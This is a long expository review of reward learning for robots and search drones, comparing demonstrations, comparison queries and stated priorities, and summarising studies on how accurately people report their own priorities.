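The experts worked on one search in one landscape, and an estimate that works there may not work elsewhere. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show this with a simulated robot that trades a short route against a smooth one. Two estimates were equally far from the user's true weights, but one led to the better route in the first setting and the other in the second. In three robot-planning tasks, they also measured the share of the best possible reward that each estimate earned in different settings. The correlation of these shares between settings averaged 0.44 and 0.48 in two of the tasks, and 0.80 in the third.

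Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so for studies with people, Wilde and Alonso-Mora point to measures that need only the person's answers, such as how well a learner predicts choices it has not seen. The results depend on which choices the researchers include. For RINAO, the natural test would be to predict choices about a second search area with different terrain and no reward map to look at beforehand.

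The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would suit such a test. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, developed it to compare a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward function gives:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

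In one example, a self-driving car's reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who completes nine trips in ten safely and crashes on the other averages 4, so the reward function ranks that driver above a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, a parked car, a crash and the risky driver) form six pairs. The reward function agrees with most people on five pairs and disagrees on one, for a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

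We can also compute the coefficient for the three flights from the maximum-margin example. The operator ranks them slope, scrub, north valley. The learner's first guess, which had the trail weight backwards, ranks them scrub, slope, north valley and scores 0.33. Its final weights put the slope first but tie the other two, and score 0.82. The best demonstration measure would give the final weights a perfect score because it depends only on the top choice.

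The coefficient depends only on order, so it stays the same when a reward function is multiplied by any positive number. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that shaping can't change it if the trajectories in each pair start the same way. For this result to apply, a team comparing two flights would have to launch both from the same point.

On this scale, the preference-choice results (agreement on 57 and 49 percent of pairs) would be coefficients of 0.14 and −0.02 if nobody had been unsure. Neither method had learned much about how these experts would choose between difficult options.

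Ranking 12 paths gives 66 pairwise comparisons, whereas the experts made 12 by choosing between separate pairs. In Muslimani and colleagues' test domain, a 4×4 grid, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but a search area of 3,900 cells would probably need more trajectories. In the same study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 93 percent of the time when they could see the coefficient and 65 percent when they couldn't. They also took about half as long on average with the coefficient, but that difference was not significant after correction, and the measured times did not include producing the ranking.

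In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. To deal with the order problem, the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without the coefficient, so nobody carried over learning from one condition to the other. They then trained a landing program on each person's final weights and counted successful landings, which tests the behavior a reward function produces and not just how well it matches someone's answers.

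Landings succeeded 63 percent of the time for the six people with the coefficient and 20 percent of the time for the five without it. The spread in the smaller group implies that one person's weights always worked and the other four people's never did. Random assignment therefore needs far more than ten experts, and most rescue teams would struggle to supply them.

A crossover design could work with fewer experts. Each expert would work on two different searches, stating priorities in one and drawing paths in the other. The order of the methods and which search each is used for would be chosen at random. A researcher would time both tasks, including revisions, and collect the test answers before the expert saw any reward map. To separate the effect of the input type from that of the algorithm, the same learner would use both inputs with the same priors. Ray and colleagues say RINAO could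 accept drawn paths without changes to its algorithm, which would make this practical.

RINAO still needs to be tested in a real search. Ray and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, along with the single scenario and the short training. Most experts had used RINAO for less than an hour, whereas people normally train for dozens of hours to use drones in public safety.

The group has since run a live test, described in Aerospace America. Thirty-four people, half of them new to flying drones, each had 40 minutes to find six traffic cones on the Colorado campus while handling radio messages and distractions. They could switch between the reward map, waypoints and a joystick, but none of them taught the drone by drawing example flights. According to Ray, those who used the map found more cones and had a better sense of the situation, though this may be because the better searchers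 chose the map. The group had not yet published the results when he spoke to the magazine, and he has founded a company to sell a tablet built on similar ideas.

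## Simulations and robot studies that compare showing with telling

RINAO's estimates agreed with ten rescuers at least as well as those of IRL, but nobody timed the rescuers, and the test compared only one kind of telling with one kind of showing. Other researchers have compared more kinds of input, mostly with robot arms and simulators, and some measured how long people took. Five of these studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and are now dated, because language models can do some of the work their designers did by hand, such as listing the features that matter in a task. Two studies from 2026 return to the same questions.

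### Marking places: subgoals and search waypoints

A driver backing into a narrow bay has to turn at roughly the right spot, and anyone walking from one room to another has to use the door. Pan and Shen (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call these unavoidable states subgoals and let a person mark them:

1. The person gives one or two complete demonstrations and marks the subgoals, which divide the task into stretches.
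2. The learner makes a first estimate of the reward function and tries to travel from each subgoal to the next.
3. If it needs too many steps for a stretch (5 to 20 more than the shortest route, depending on the task), the person demonstrates that stretch only.
4. The learner updates its estimate from all the demonstrations and from its own failed attempts, whose feature totals it tries to stay away from.

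If a task has three stretches of equal length, correcting one of them takes a third as many steps as a new full demonstration.

Pan and Shen tested this on grid maps of up to 32×32 cells and in a parking simulator with about 5,000 states. Their learner generally needed fewer demonstrated steps than maximum-entropy IRL to reach a given level of performance. It also generally did better than a version in which the person repeated the whole task after every failure. They say their method needs "only a fraction" of the usual data, but they show this in curves and don't give a percentage. The choice of subgoals mattered, since randomly placed ones worked on the 12×12 map but not on the 16×16 map.

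The human effort is harder to judge, because software produced all the demonstrations by computing shortest paths. A person only placed the marks, and the curves count demonstrated steps but not marks. Pan and Shen also suggest that maximum-entropy IRL did badly partly because it had more data to work through and might have needed more training rounds, so some of the gap may come from computing time.

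The test journeys hid another weakness because they ended at the same destination as the training journeys. Maximum-entropy IRL rewards whatever people do often, so extra demonstrations around a door make the door itself look valuable, even though the person only wanted to get through it. If the destination moved, the learned reward could still draw the robot to the door.

Subgoals would not help much in the hiker search, where a drone can cross a ridge almost anywhere. Marked places suit a search better when they show where to look next. Lodel, Wilde and colleagues (2026) use them this way in *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search*. Their simulated robot looks for an object in an unfamiliar building. It keeps a list of frontiers, the places where explored space meets unexplored space, and an expert can overrule it by picking the next frontier to visit.

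The learner assumes that the expert weighs the objects visible near each frontier, the amount of unexplored space there, and the distance. Each waypoint counts as a preference for the chosen frontier over every other one available, so a waypoint chosen from ten open frontiers gives nine comparisons. The software records which frontiers were available, so it doesn't have to infer the alternatives as it would with a point marked on an ordinary map. However, a busy expert may not have considered them all.

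For each comparison, the learner uses the noisy-choice formula with the same one-in-ten allowance for mistakes as RINAO.

In the main test, the robot started in a kitchen and had to find a bed. Lodel and colleagues trained it on waypoints from 30 simulated searches and tested it on 34 new floor plans, repeating the training ten times. Its median route was 36 percent shorter than that of a robot that ignored objects while exploring, and the trained robot was faster in 88 percent of runs. When it had to find a toilet, and several bathrooms looked equally promising, its routes were only about 15 percent shorter on average.

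With the training data cut to five searches, or 23 waypoints in all, the results were somewhat worse but still clearly better than exploring without priorities. So little data was enough partly because the expert was a program that chose waypoints by nearly the same formula the learner assumed. The results changed little when Lodel and colleagues made the program noisier or less likely to intervene. They leave learning from real people to future work, and they compared their method with plain exploration, not with IRL.

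Their planner limits the effect of wrong priorities. It scores each frontier by multiplying the unexplored space visible from it by the sum of its learned priority (scaled so that the highest is 1) and a constant. With a constant of 0.2, a top-priority frontier with 10 units of unexplored space scores 12, and one with zero priority but 40 units scores 8. The robot tends to visit the first one sooner but still gets to the second, so an operator who was wrong about where the hiker went would delay the search of the other areas without preventing it.

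### One demonstration, then questions

Palan and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparison queries in a method called DemPref and tested it on a Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. Fifteen people taught the arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table, steering it from a keyboard. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations for Bayesian IRL and once with one demonstration and 15 comparison queries for DemPref. About half the participants started with each method.

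The researchers chose these amounts because they produced about equally accurate estimates with a simulated user. But real people judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task (p = 0.02), and many said they had struggled to control the arm.

The IRL robot often didn't reach for the target. In several cases, the learner had put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test layout, the block stood closer to the robot than in training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target. The theory predicts this kind of failure, because demonstrations in one layout leave the size of a penalty uncertain.

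People did not find DemPref easier to use. Training took about 30 minutes of human time, and the software took about 45 seconds to generate each query, or about 11 minutes for 15 queries. Several participants complained about the wait.

#### Why the demonstration comes first

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended DemPref and proved that demonstrations should come before questions. To illustrate, suppose the learner knows the trail weight is 2 and thinks the north-valley penalty is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The operator never makes mistakes, and the true penalty is 3.

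- If the demonstration comes first, the operator flies the slope route, which is best only if the penalty is above 1.2. That leaves 2 and 3. The learner then asks whether the penalty is above 2.5 and finds the answer.
- If the question comes first, the learner asks whether the penalty is above 1.5, because that splits the four values evenly. The answer leaves 2 and 3. The operator then demonstrates the slope route, which fits both values equally well, and the learner still doesn't know which is right.

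The same two kinds of input yield two bits of information when the demonstration comes first and one bit when the questions come first. In general, the total is the information in the demonstration, which is the same in either order, plus whatever the answers add to it. The answers add more when the learner already has the demonstration, because it can aim its questions at what the demonstration left open. Asking first has no similar advantage, because a person's demonstration doesn't depend on what the learner is unsure about.

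This argument is exact for a single question. In a longer series, the learner picks each question for its immediate value, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy is not guaranteed to be close to the best. They therefore ran simulations with 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out was much worse, especially in the early questions.

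The proof also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any time. Someone who has just answered 15 questions about a robot might demonstrate more carefully, and experiments with simulated users can't test this.

#### Which questions to ask

The Fetch study chose questions by an older rule, which favoured those whose answers the learner found hardest to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule gives a choice between two identical paths the highest possible rating. The rule can also lead a self-driving car to ask whether someone would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

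Bıyık and colleagues replaced the rule for choosing questions with expected information, which scores a choice between two identical paths at 0 bits. They tested it with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on the Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions of each type without knowing which was which, and participants found the new questions significantly easier in all three tasks. A later study that Bıyık and colleagues cite found that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has in fact learned.

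Expected information also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets the minimum number of bits each question must be expected to provide, and the learner stops when no question meets its minimum. For instance, the earlier question about the slope and the north valley had an expected information of about 0.12 bits, so the learner would ask it if the minimum were 0.1 bits but not if it were 0.15. To set these minimums, someone has to decide how many seconds of a rescuer's time a bit is worth.

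Palan and colleagues also tried including the demonstration as an option in the questions. The person ranks it against two new paths, and the favourite of the three goes into the next question. This helped most when the first demonstration was poor. Ten such questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones in a simulated moon landing, and as many more than 25 in a driving simulator. The 15 people in the Fetch study did not use this version.

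### Setting weights one map at a time

A person can also write the reward function directly by moving a slider for each feature weight until the robot behaves well. This is frustrating when the same weights must work in several places, since a change that improves the robot's behavior in one place often worsens it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people set separate weights for each place. The learner then treats each set as evidence about a single true reward function, using the model from inverse reward design.

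In the hiker search, one map might have trails and streams, and another streams and woods. If the operator weights trails above streams on the first map and streams above woods on the second, the learner can infer that trails matter more than woods, although the operator never had to compare them.

Ratner and colleagues ran two main studies through an online platform. Thirty people set weights for five grid maps with different terrains, and 60 set four weights for a robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone set separate weights for each map and also one set for all of them. On average, separate weights took 51.4 percent less time. They also led to 69.8 percent less regret on maps the participants had not seen. Regret is the reward a robot loses by following the estimated reward function instead of the true one.

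Three follow-up studies, with 80 people each, showed where the advantage was smaller:

- Separate weights saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.
- They helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. When every map had all five, people had to balance everything at once anyway.
- Maps on which few sets of weights produced the right path took longer to solve but gave better estimates, because the correct answers ruled out more alternatives.

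These results provide little evidence about whether writing weights is better than demonstrating, because the study compared two ways of writing weights. The participants also weren't expressing their own wishes. Ratner and colleagues showed them the path the robot should take and asked them to find weights that produced it. An IRL program could have learned from that path directly. The researchers needed to know the true reward function to measure errors, but supplying the path removed the hard part of giving a demonstration.

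### Teaching a missing feature, or naming a neglected one

Sliders cover only the features on the list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that carries a cup over a laptop because it has no feature for laptops. When someone pushes the arm away, the robot estimates β, which here measures how consistent the push is with the features it has. If β is very low, no weights on those features explain the push well, so a feature is probably missing.

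One remedy is deep IRL, which uses full demonstrations and fits a neural network to the raw measurements. Bobu and colleagues ask people for a feature trace instead. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They don't have to carry the cup anywhere or do the task well.

A trace contains a lot of data because every state on it should have a higher feature value than every later state. A trace of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs, ten such traces give 1,900, and matching the starts and ends of different traces adds another 90. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs, using the noisy-choice formula to allow for wobbles in the movement. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

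Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a real arm, including keeping a cup upright and keeping a distance from people. An expert user supplied 20 traces for most features and 40 for two harder ones. They checked the learned features at 10,000 arm positions, many far from any trace. They then ran a user study in simulation with people new to the method. They report that the method's rewards carried over better to new situations than those from deep IRL, with much less human input.

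The network was difficult to train on positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental patterns, so the researchers gave it one or the other. A designer therefore could not leave the feature list entirely to the user, but had to know whether the missing feature depended on position or orientation. For the cliffs missing from the hiker map, an operator could draw lines leading away from a few cliff faces, but the software would need elevation data to learn anything general from them.

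A feature can also be on the list but not be reflected in the demonstrations, as when someone carries a knife at varying distances from people. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about that distance or just wasn't attending to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models the probability of a path as depending on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention the person gave it, so a large weight with no attention predicts the same behaviour as a weight of zero.

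Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose an operator's ten flights all stay close to trails, while their closeness to streams ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The learner compares that spread with the spread among simulated demonstrators who did or didn't care about streams, and infers that the operator probably wasn't attending to them. It reports that it is uncertain about streams and requests more flights with streams in mind. It then estimates the weight for streams from the new flights and the other weights from the old ones. Before any of this, a language model removes features that wouldn't matter to most people, such as a fork on the table, so that the robot doesn't ask about them.

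In simulation, this method did better than asking about random features and nearly as well as a version that was given the feature the demonstrator had neglected. Each run used ten initial demonstrations and at most five more.

The researchers then tested the request with 12 people, who guided a real arm by hand. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In another it first performed the task as it currently understood it. In the third it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition:

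| | Asked only | Robot performed first | Robot named the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Workload score out of 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |

The gain is statistically significant but small, about 2 percent of the full range of possible results. Without the named feature, the extra demonstrations made the estimate slightly worse. The differences in time and workload were not significant. Five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred neither.

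The gain seems to come mostly from what the learner knew, and less from how people moved. When Merker and colleagues processed the third group of demonstrations without telling the learner which feature they were about, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. When they gave the learner that information in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. People moved differently after hearing the feature's name, paying less attention to the other features, but the effect on the estimate was too small to establish with 12 participants.

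A few words can change how useful a demonstration is, even when it takes just as long to give. The study was easier than real use would be, because the robot always named the right feature and the participants had been told all four goals in advance. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters. If it didn't, the person could skip the demonstrations.

### What each study cost, and where demonstrations won

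| Method | What the person supplied | People | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals (2018) | Marked key states; software gave the demonstrations | Not stated | Counted in demonstrated steps; no human time | Fewer steps than IRL, shown only as curves |
| Independent reward design (2018) | Slider weights for each map | 30 and 60 | 51% less time than one set for all maps | 70% less regret |
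| DemPref (2019) | 1 demonstration and 15 comparisons | 15 | About 30 minutes | Better robot than IRL with 5 demonstrations, but no easier to train |
| Feature traces (2021) | Movements from strong to weak feature values | An expert, then a user study | 20 to 40 traces collected per feature | Better transfer than deep IRL, with less input |
| Search waypoints (2026) | Next places to search | None (simulated experts) | 23 waypoints in the smallest test | Shorter routes than plain exploration; no IRL comparison |
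| Targeted questions (2026) | 3 demonstrations per named feature | 12 | About 17 seconds per demonstration | Small gain in reward, no saving in time or workload |

Demonstrations were more useful than comparison queries at the start of learning. In simulations by Palan and colleagues, one demonstration followed by ten queries gave as good an estimate as 30 queries alone in the driving simulator, 35 in the moon landing and 20 on the Fetch arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 queries, respectively. At 45 seconds per query, the ten replaced on the arm would be about seven and a half minutes of waiting.

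Extra demonstrations helped only where good ones were easy to give. Three were better than one in the moon landing task and, for about the first ten queries, in the driving simulator. On the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the arm demonstrations. Several flawed demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong weights, which later queries have to correct.

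The way people control the robot also affects how much time and effort a demonstration takes. Participants in the Fetch study steered an arm from a keyboard and complained about it. Those in the 2026 study moved the arm by hand and finished each demonstration in about 17 seconds. They could have given two more demonstrations in the 45 seconds DemPref needed to generate one question.

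## Whether people state their priorities accurately

In the rescue test, one expert prioritized the lower valley and then drew three paths through the upper one. Those two inputs can't both be a good guide to where the drone should go. Tapping a tablet takes less effort than drawing a path, but if the tap doesn't match what the operator cares about, the drone uses its battery flying over the wrong ground. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people know what drives their own choices.

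### The case against self-report

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson set out the sceptical view in 1977. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* as the claim that people are largely unaware of what lies behind most of their choices, and mostly guess at explanations afterwards. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the rightmost and 12 percent the leftmost. The shoppers put their choice down to quality, and almost all denied that position had affected it.

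In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies in which people rated many cases and reported how much weight they gave each factor. Researchers compared the reported weights with statistical estimates of how much each factor affected the ratings. People overstated the weight they gave minor factors and understated how heavily they relied on one or two major ones.

Suppose an operator really weights trails at 0.95 and streams at 0.05, but reports 0.6 and 0.4. Of the three flight plans compared earlier, the operator would want plan A, with 10 km of trail and no stream, but the drone would fly plan B, with 9 km of trail and 8 km of stream. By the operator's real weights, A scores 9.5 and B scores 8.95, so this particular error lowers the score by about 6 percent.

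Reported and statistical weights may differ partly because they measure different things. A statistical weight often measures how much a factor moved the ratings, which depends on how much the factor varied. Suppose an operator gives each kilometre of trail a weight of 0.6 and each kilometre of stream a weight of 0.4, and every candidate flight covers 9 or 10 km of trail and 0 to 8 km of stream. Trails can then change a flight's score by at most 0.6, while streams can change it by up to 3.2. An analyst would find that streams account for almost all the differences in score, yet the operator would be right to say that a kilometre of trail matters more.

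Morris and colleagues also object that the studies of the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone weighs all the factors and adds them up, when many people use shortcuts. Under that assumption, someone who accurately reports using a shortcut appears to be mistaken.

### Asking people how they chose

Morris and colleagues therefore built a test that allows for shortcuts:

1. A person makes 100 choices between two options, each described in a table by nine attributes. For rented homes, these include size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic.
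2. The person rates how much they cared about each attribute and says which direction they preferred.
3. The person also reports whether they used each of three shortcuts. These are deciding on a single attribute, giving every attribute they considered the same weight, and noting only which option is better on an attribute, ignoring by how much.
4. The researchers fit models to the 100 choices to estimate the person's weights and shortcuts, then compare these with the reports.

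Two studies used imaginary homes. A third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each study and kept about 240 after exclusions. They told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
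|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average error in a weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported all three shortcuts correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

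A correlation of 1 would mean the reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with the fitted ones. About half the people in the home studies based their decisions on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to report their priorities accurately, but the second row shows that the result does not depend on these people.

Errors of this size would matter only for close decisions. The operator's weights of 2 for trails and −3 for the north valley become 0.67 and −1 when scaled so that the larger has magnitude 1. The slope flight beats the north-valley flight whenever the valley penalty is more than 0.6 times the trail weight. If both weights were wrong by 0.21 in the worst direction, they would be 0.88 and −0.79, and the drone would still take the slope. The error could change the decision if a drone could cross one valley cell to reach two extra trail cells. By the true weights, it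 would gain 1.33 and lose 1, so it should cross. If the operator reported a trail weight that was 0.21 too low, the gain would fall to 0.91 and the drone would not cross. With an error of 0.13, it would still cross.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The average guess was 0.44 overall and 0.32 among senior faculty. Only three people guessed 0.80, and nobody guessed higher.

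A further test resembles IRL with a human as the learner. The researchers showed a second group of people all 100 choices that one participant had made and paid them more for reporting that participant's weights more accurately. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Asking people was therefore a better guide to their weights than watching their choices, at least when the watcher was a person.

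The weights people reported in a few ratings contained between 72 and 81 percent of the information in the weights that a good algorithm inferred from their choices. According to the researchers' simulations, the algorithm needed about 100 choices per person. The task made people wait seven seconds before each choice, so 100 choices took at least 11 minutes and 40 seconds. The comparison can't show that reported weights are more accurate than inferred ones, because the researchers treated the inferred weights as correct.

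People knew less about how they combined the attributes. Participants identified the right set of shortcuts roughly two or three times in six, compared with one in six for guessing. Only 40 percent of them used the full weighted sum that a linear reward function assumes. An operator who says "trails first" may therefore be right that trails matter most but wrong about whether they would give up a kilometre of trail for eight kilometres of stream. Asking about that trade-off would be a useful check.

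Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not explain most of the variation. Reasoning ability, attention, self-rated insight and reported experience of choosing homes or films did not predict accuracy. A rescue team would have no obvious way to pick members who report their priorities accurately, and seniority might not help.

These results cover choices people had already made from a table that listed every attribute. A rescuer states priorities before the flight, while looking at a map, and has to think of the attributes too. Morris and colleagues say that people may find it harder to notice influences that nobody has spelled out. This may also explain why the stocking shoppers did so much worse, since nobody had listed position as a possible reason and people don't think of it as one.

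### Ratings against choices in market research

Market researchers have compared the two approaches for decades, because they need to know how much buyers care about each attribute of a product. In conjoint analysis, they show people whole products, ask them to rate the products or choose between them, and infer the weights from the answers. This works much like comparison queries. In the self-explicated approach, they ask people to rate how desirable each version of an attribute is and how important the attribute is, then multiply the two ratings and add up the results across attributes.

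In 1997, Srinivasan and Park tried to improve on the ratings by adding a conjoint exercise built around the attributes each person had rated highest. The ratings alone predicted people's choices slightly better than the combination did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In 2011, Netzer and Srinivasan changed how people are asked to state the importance of a product's attributes. People ranked the attributes, then divided points between pairs that software chose to be as informative as possible. In studies of digital cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14, this method predicted later choices significantly better than either a leading conjoint method or ordinary self-explicated ratings.

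A rescue interface could use the same format. RINAO gives every prioritised map feature the same starting weight of 6, so an operator who ticks trails and streams weights them equally. By splitting 100 points 60 to 40 between them, the operator could instead show that trails matter one and a half times as much. Five such splits, each between neighbours in a ranking, would give the relative weights of all six map features. Shoppers have an easier task than rescuers, though, because the manufacturer has already chosen which attributes to list on the box.

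### How the question changes the answer

The market researchers and Morris's team both test stated weights against choices, which assumes that the choices reveal what people want. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues show that people's choices between trajectories depend on how researchers ask for them (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*).

People can interpret "Which flight is better?" in at least two ways. Suppose a drone can earn at most 20 points from its search. Flight A spends its first two steps over a short piece of trail, earning 4 points, and ends where only 5 more are within reach. Flight B spends the same two steps crossing bare ground, earning nothing, and ends at the start of a long trail worth 20. If an operator sees only those two steps and judges the points collected so far, A is better, with 4 points to B's 0. If they judge how good the decisions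 were, B is better, because A gave up 11 of the 20 possible points. Most reward-learning software is designed as if people answer in the first way, but earlier research cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the second describes people's answers better.

Researchers tried three ways of bringing people's answers into line with the software's assumption. Showing people the relevant totals worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Training people in the intended way of judging worked about as well, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply it in a new task, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question took the least effort and had a significant effect only in some settings.

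In some studies, people changed their answers because they believed a machine would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. A drone operator who knows that the drone will learn from their choice between flights might pick the one that sets a good example rather than the one they prefer.

A mismatch between what someone says and what they choose can result from the question they were asked, and a reward alignment score based on those choices has the same problem. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their coefficient may mislead a reward designer if the person's rankings do not reflect their true beliefs.

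### Showing people where they contradict themselves

Software can show people where their stated priorities conflict with their rankings and let them decide which is wrong. Chao Zhang and Abe Davis of Cornell University presented one such tool, Interactive Explainable Ranking, at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026. Older ranking tools compute the order from the user's weights, so the two can never conflict. According to the CHI 2026 map, Interactive Explainable Ranking lets users edit the order, the criteria and the weights separately, and displays any conflicts.

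For example, suppose a drone operator scores the three flight plans with a weight of 0.8 on trails and 0.2 on streams. Plan B gets 8.8 points, plan A gets 8, and plan C, with 4 km of trail and 10 km of stream, gets 5.2. But when the operator compares the plans directly, they put C above A. They could decide that this choice was a mistake and reverse it. They could lower the trail weight below 0.625, where C overtakes A. Or they could realise that C passes the cliffs, which neither weight covers, and add a criterion.

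The Cornell tool can prompt the third response. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial que detecta contradicciones entre lo que las personas dicen* (2026) gives the example of someone who ranks cars by price, reliability and fuel economy but keeps choosing red ones. The tool suggests adding colour to the list, which it can do because its data include each car's colour. RINAO could not suggest adding cliffs in the same way, because its map does not include them.

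The evidence that the tool helps is limited. Zhang and Davis compared it with a traditional ranking tool and found statistically significant results, but they don't call them conclusive because the sample was small. In another trial, four people ranked short films and felt they had moved from gut reactions to judgments based on criteria. Four teaching assistants also used the tool to grade ten student projects from an earlier course, and their scores agreed well with one another and with the original marks. Agreement with old marks is a reasonable test of grading, but it doesn't show whether the users' criteria came to reflect their values more accurately.

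A simpler check compares a person's statements with one another. *CritLens* (2026), a tool for making decisions from reviews, asks users to compare criteria in pairs and looks for conflicting answers. If an operator says that trails matter twice as much as streams, and streams three times as much as woods, then trails should matter six times as much as woods. If the operator instead says that trails matter twice as much as woods, the answers conflict. The tool measures conflict with a consistency ratio, where 0 means perfect consistency. Its two examples score 0.004 and 0.112, and the operator's three answers would score about 0.12. *CritLens* also marks the criteria responsible so that the user knows which answers to revisit. An operator's answers could be consistent and still have nothing to do with where they would actually send the drone.

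### When experts write the reward function

Even people who design reward functions for a living, and know exactly how a machine will use the numbers, rarely keep the first numbers they write down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars. The researchers behind eight of them described how they had arrived at their reward functions, and in all eight cases they had adjusted weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

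Weights that come out of this process are the numbers that made one learning program behave well on the roads the designer tried, so they aren't really a report of what the designer values. Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that a reward function tuned with one learning algorithm can work poorly with another. They also watched experts design rewards, and many judged how good each action was in each state separately, although the algorithm maximises the total reward.

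The hiker search shows how that goes wrong. Suppose a designer awards 2 points for each moment over a trail and 0.8 for each moment over a nearby slope, but forgets to reduce the value of a second visit. Each number is sensible by itself. With a discount factor of 0.9, though, a drone earns 20 points by hovering over one trail cell indefinitely and about 14.3 by alternating between trail and slope cells, so the best policy is to hover in place.

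Designers usually catch an error like this the first time they watch the drone. Errors that appear only in unusual situations are harder to catch. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that looks for those situations and shows them to the designer. With simulated designers, it led to better reward functions than testing in random environments or in the ones that looked most difficult. In one of the most useful tests, the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other vehicles, a situation a designer would probably have skipped as too easy.

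Other remedies allow for the written numbers being imperfect. Inverse reward design, for example, treats them as evidence about what the designer wants. Ratner and colleagues tested having people set separate weights for each map, which lets them work on one situation at a time.

### Demonstrations misstate priorities too

Inaccuracy in stated priorities would favour demonstrations only if demonstrations were more accurate. A person's actions reflect their skill, habits and equipment as well as their priorities. People who steered a seven-jointed robot arm from a keyboard produced movements they didn't want, and a driver may take the same road every day because they have never tried another.

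If someone used one of the shortcuts that Morris and colleagues found and chose homes by size alone, a learner watching those choices would set the other eight weights to zero. Some people who choose this way may not care about traffic at all, while others may care but find it too much to weigh nine rows of a table a hundred times. Both groups make the same choices, so researchers can distinguish them only by asking. Morris and colleagues asked people which strategy they thought they should have used, but left those answers for later analysis.

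This also limits what their correlations show about stated priorities. The participants reported what had driven their choices, whereas a rescuer who says "trails first" is saying what should drive the drone's choices. If the rescuer tends to forget streams when tired, an accurate report of past behaviour would leave out streams, even though a good statement of priorities would include them.

Mistakes in stated priorities are easier to find than mistakes in demonstrations because the operator can read the priorities directly. It is easy to see that a list puts trails at the top and leaves out streams, but hard to spot a mistake in 14 drawn paths. Software could also display the weights it has inferred from the paths so that the operator can correct them, though those corrections would themselves be stated priorities.

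### When a stated priority is likely to hold

The evidence that people state their priorities accurately is strongest when the features are few and already named. Morris and colleagues gave people nine attributes, and the market researchers used up to 14. The Cornell tool also needs criteria that people can state clearly, and according to Inc. Russia, nobody yet knows how well it works where preferences are hard to describe. RINAO's six map features are easy to name, but an experienced searcher would probably find it harder to describe what makes a slope look worth a second pass.

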